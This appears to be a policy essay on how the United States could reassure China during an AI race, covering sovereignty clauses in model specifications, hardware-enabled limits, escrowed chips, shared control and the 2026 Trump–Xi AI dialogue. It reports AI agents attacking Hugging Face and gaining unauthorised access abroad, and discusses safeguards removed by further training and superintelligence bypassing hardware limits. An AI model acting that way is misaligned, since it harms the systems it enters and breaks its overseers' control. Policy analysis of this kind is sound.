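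Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each year that a restrained American government turns aggressive and stays that way. The chance that this happens within five years is about 14 per cent, which is below the 20 per cent that the Chinese leaders in the example would tolerate. Within ten years it is about 26 per cent. (This assumes that an aggressive government would trample China despite any penalty. A large enough penalty would solve the type shift problem too, since it would not depend on anyone's good character.)

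Foreclosure guarantees are meant to avoid both problems. They are actions a state takes now that make it very difficult or impossible for it to trample others later, whatever its leaders want by then. For example, engineers might build AI systems that always refuse to design weapons for a first strike, even if the president orders it.

### Writing sovereignty into a model's specification

AI companies publish documents, often called model specifications, that describe how they intend their models to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a clause on respecting other states' sovereignty, which developers would then train their models to follow. The United States has already promised to respect other states' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, a 1972 joint statement with China.

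The clause would first have to define sovereignty. China claims Taiwan, so an American AI that helped Taiwan's army could be violating Chinese sovereignty or helping to resist an invasion, depending on who wrote the clause. Wording vague enough for both the American and Chinese governments to accept might not settle Taiwan's status, the question most likely to cause a war between them.

Chinese officials could read the document and test the public version of the model. They would also need to know that the American armed forces were not using a version without the clause, and that no secret data centre held another powerful model. To rule out secret models, they might have to track a large share of the computing power in the United States. The American government would probably refuse such inspections if they could reveal how to build better AI.

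The owner could easily undo the clause, because a little further training can remove a model's safeguards. To make this harder to do secretly, Patell and Guest propose requiring an audit whenever someone removes the clause, limiting access to the altered models, and having a public procedure for changing the specification. A president determined to use the AI for conquest could ignore these rules, though he might need more people to go along with him.

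Even an AI that kept the clause could help to build a successor without it. Developers could try to make each model refuse to work on a successor that lacked the clause, but that would make the models hard to correct if their goals turned out to be wrong. The United States would be reassuring China while increasing the risk from misaligned AI. Someone could also use the same method to make a much worse principle permanent.

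### Limiting what the hardware can do

The United States could instead build limits into the chips that run AI. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which would enforce agreed rules about what the hardware may do. Such limits should be harder to remove than limits trained into a model, because someone would have to tamper with the hardware. But the technology may take several years to develop.

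Foreign inspectors could examine some of the chips, but they would have to trust that the rest were the same. They would also need to know that the United States was not making unrestricted chips elsewhere. A state with superintelligence might use it to design new chips or to bypass the limits on the old ones, so the limits could fail when its rivals most needed them.

Deciding what to prohibit would also be hard. An AI forbidden to design weapons might still discover a new material or a cheaper way to launch satellites, and human engineers could use either to build weapons. Rules strict enough to prevent this would also block much of what people want from advanced AI.

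### Deposits abroad and weapons that cannot strike first

Patell and Guest consider the remaining schemes speculative. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would deposit something valuable with an independent third party and forfeit the deposit if it attacked. If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to attack. So they suggest placing AI chips permanently in another country and letting Americans use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

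A rival could check this fairly easily by counting the chips. The rival would still worry about how many chips the United States had at home, and whether American forces could take back the ones abroad. The host could destroy the chips it held as soon as an attack on the rival began, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once. Finding a deposit that stayed valuable would be harder. Patell and Guest even mention historical artefacts, because AI can't make more of them.

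In the model, a state that makes a deposit loses it if its rival attacks anyway. The United States therefore has a reason to deposit little until it trusts China, but China may want a large deposit before it trusts the United States.

Another idea is the active shield, proposed by Eric Drexler in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a weapon that can fire only after its owner has come under attack. A rival would have to be confident that the weapon worked this way, that nobody could remove the restriction, and that the owner did not also have plenty of ordinary weapons. The owner might also fake an attack on itself to unlock the shield, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked.

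Simpler restrictions would be easier to trust. A missile could switch itself off if it entered a certain country's airspace, and it would only need to track its own position to do so. But the United States couldn't put this restriction on its nuclear deterrent, because missiles that can't enter Russian airspace can't retaliate against Russia. The restriction would make more sense for new weapons that AI had helped to design. States already put locks on nuclear weapons to stop their own troops from firing them without permission. But these locks wouldn't reassure a rival that fears the government itself, because the government controls them.

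A third scheme, automatic degradation, would punish an attacker by damaging the attacker's own equipment. For example, if sensors detected an American first strike, they could cut the power to American military data centres. But an enemy might fake evidence of a strike to switch the data centres off.

Ordinary laws may be more useful than any of these devices. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a larger part in decisions to use force, and foreign governments can read American laws and see whether presidents obey them. Congress could repeal such a law, but usually only after a public debate. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so similar wording might not cover an AI-run first strike that involved no soldiers and ended in an afternoon.

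### Does reassurance concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a preventive war with China or Russia would be terrible even if the United States won. This is their reply to Americans who would object to making concessions to adversaries. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to make war less likely rather than to ensure that it could win one.

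This is a good answer for measures that require little sacrifice, but less so for those that require a lot. Suppose a preventive war would do the United States 100 units of harm, and restraint cuts the chance of one from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. Restraint then prevents 1 unit of expected harm. A law about consulting Congress probably does less harm than that, but giving up a large part of the country's most advanced weapons might do far more. If RAND is right that preventive war is unlikely, only the measures that require less sacrifice may be worthwhile.

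The ability to make binding promises could also be a weakness, because a government that has it can't refuse a demand for such a promise by saying it is unable to make one. Patell and Guest acknowledge that adversaries might use threats to make the United States bind itself in ways that go well beyond respecting their sovereignty.

### Bringing rivals into the aligned group

With restraint, the AI's owner promises not to harm rivals but leaves them outside the group the AI serves. The owner could instead bring them into that group by sharing the benefits, such as money and new medicines, or by sharing control over what the AI does.

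Benefits are more reassuring when the owner cannot take them back. It could stop a yearly payment at any time, but it could not take back the formula for a cancer drug once another country's factories were making it. Patell and Guest note that American diplomats could emphasise common gains of this kind, such as ending diseases. But a cancer drug would not protect China's government from being overthrown.

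A copy of the AI itself would give the other government far more protection, and the owner could not easily take it back. But sharing it would end the owner's lead, so few leaders would agree to it. If the AI was misaligned or dangerous when used carelessly, sharing it would also spread that danger to a second government.

Shared control might let both governments approve or veto important uses of one AI. The American Thor missiles stationed in Britain until 1963 are a small precedent, because an American and a British officer had to turn separate keys before launch. Chinese officials working inside a joint AI project would learn much more about it than they could from published documents. But both they and the Americans could also learn how to build a secret copy.

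States would probably find it easier to agree to share control while nobody knows who will win the race. Suppose a state values sole control at 10, control by its rival at 0 and joint control at 7, because half of an enormous gain would be nearly as good as all of it. If it has an even chance of winning, competing has an expected value of 5, so it prefers to share. Once its chance of winning rises above 70 per cent, it prefers to compete, so a clear leader may no longer want to share.

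Negotiations over AI could also fail because each government is afraid to go first, as happened with atomic energy. In 1946 the United States, the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed giving an international authority control over dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

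Even a successful American–Chinese project would leave out nearly four fifths of humanity and the seven other nuclear-armed states, which have about 5,400 usable warheads, most of them Russian. It might not serve all Americans and Chinese either, since leaders could use joint control to protect themselves from their own citizens. But it would probably make war between the two leading AI powers much less likely, because neither would have to wait to see what the other would do with superintelligence.

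### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller would rely less on trust. Their AGI Rideout strategy aims to help the United States avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down. To do this, the country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the measures that stabilised nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

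Promising restraint makes a rival less afraid to wait. Rideout instead reduces what the rival could gain by attacking. Whatever China believes about American intentions, it can see that bombing a few data centres would achieve little. The United States can also start work on Rideout alone, without inspections or a treaty. MAIM, by contrast, would need each side's AI projects to remain open to sabotage.

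But Rideout does not address the rival's fear of what will happen if it waits. If China could neither trust the United States nor stop the US AI project, it might threaten nuclear war. It would feel safer if it also made itself harder to overpower by better protecting its submarines, communications and computer networks. Resilience on both sides could therefore reduce both this fear and what either side would gain by attacking, although each government might suspect the other of strengthening its defences to prepare for an attack.

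Mazarr recommends that a country pursue both restraint and resilience, along with better intelligence about foreign AI and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He calls this combination "Resilient Equilibrium". He thinks AI is more likely to create many separate dangers, including accidents and terrorism, than to lead to a sudden bid for world domination. In February 2026 he wrote that the first incidents might come within months, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. Resilience would help against such incidents whether or not any government was planning a war.

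### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments have so far taken only small steps. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May 2026 to start talks on AI, and their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. At the White House later that month, the two presidents agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for defusing serious incidents. The White House announced that the next exchange would take place by November, but did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

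The two governments describe the dialogue differently. The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. China's foreign ministry calls it an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence and wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

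On 10 November Bessent added that the two sides expected to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

The channel could help with accidental intrusions. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says a likely reason to use it would be that an AI agent had gained unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report such incidents and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly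 reach both leaders.

Speed would also make the message more believable. If Washington reported an intrusion before China had noticed it, China could find and remove the intruder, so a government planning an attack would have little reason to send the message. An explanation sent after China had found the intruder would be much less convincing. OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, so today the explanation would often come too late.

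It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as planned. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the White House may count that as the exchange. China announced that a new US–China trade board had held its first meeting on 13 November, but there seems to have been no similar announcement about the AI dialogue.

Accounts of what the presidents agreed in Shenzhen also differ. Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only Xi's more general wish to keep AI under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes. Asked what the minimal guardrails he had endorsed would involve, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions,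 according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

These agreements cover accidents and human control, and neither president is reported to have promised not to trample the other's country. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can still help with the type shift problem, because each meeting gives a rival new evidence about the current government's intentions. It could also help states reach commitments that require greater sacrifices.

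Neither the US nor China seems close to promising restraint. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. Three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China objected, and later that week its commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports.
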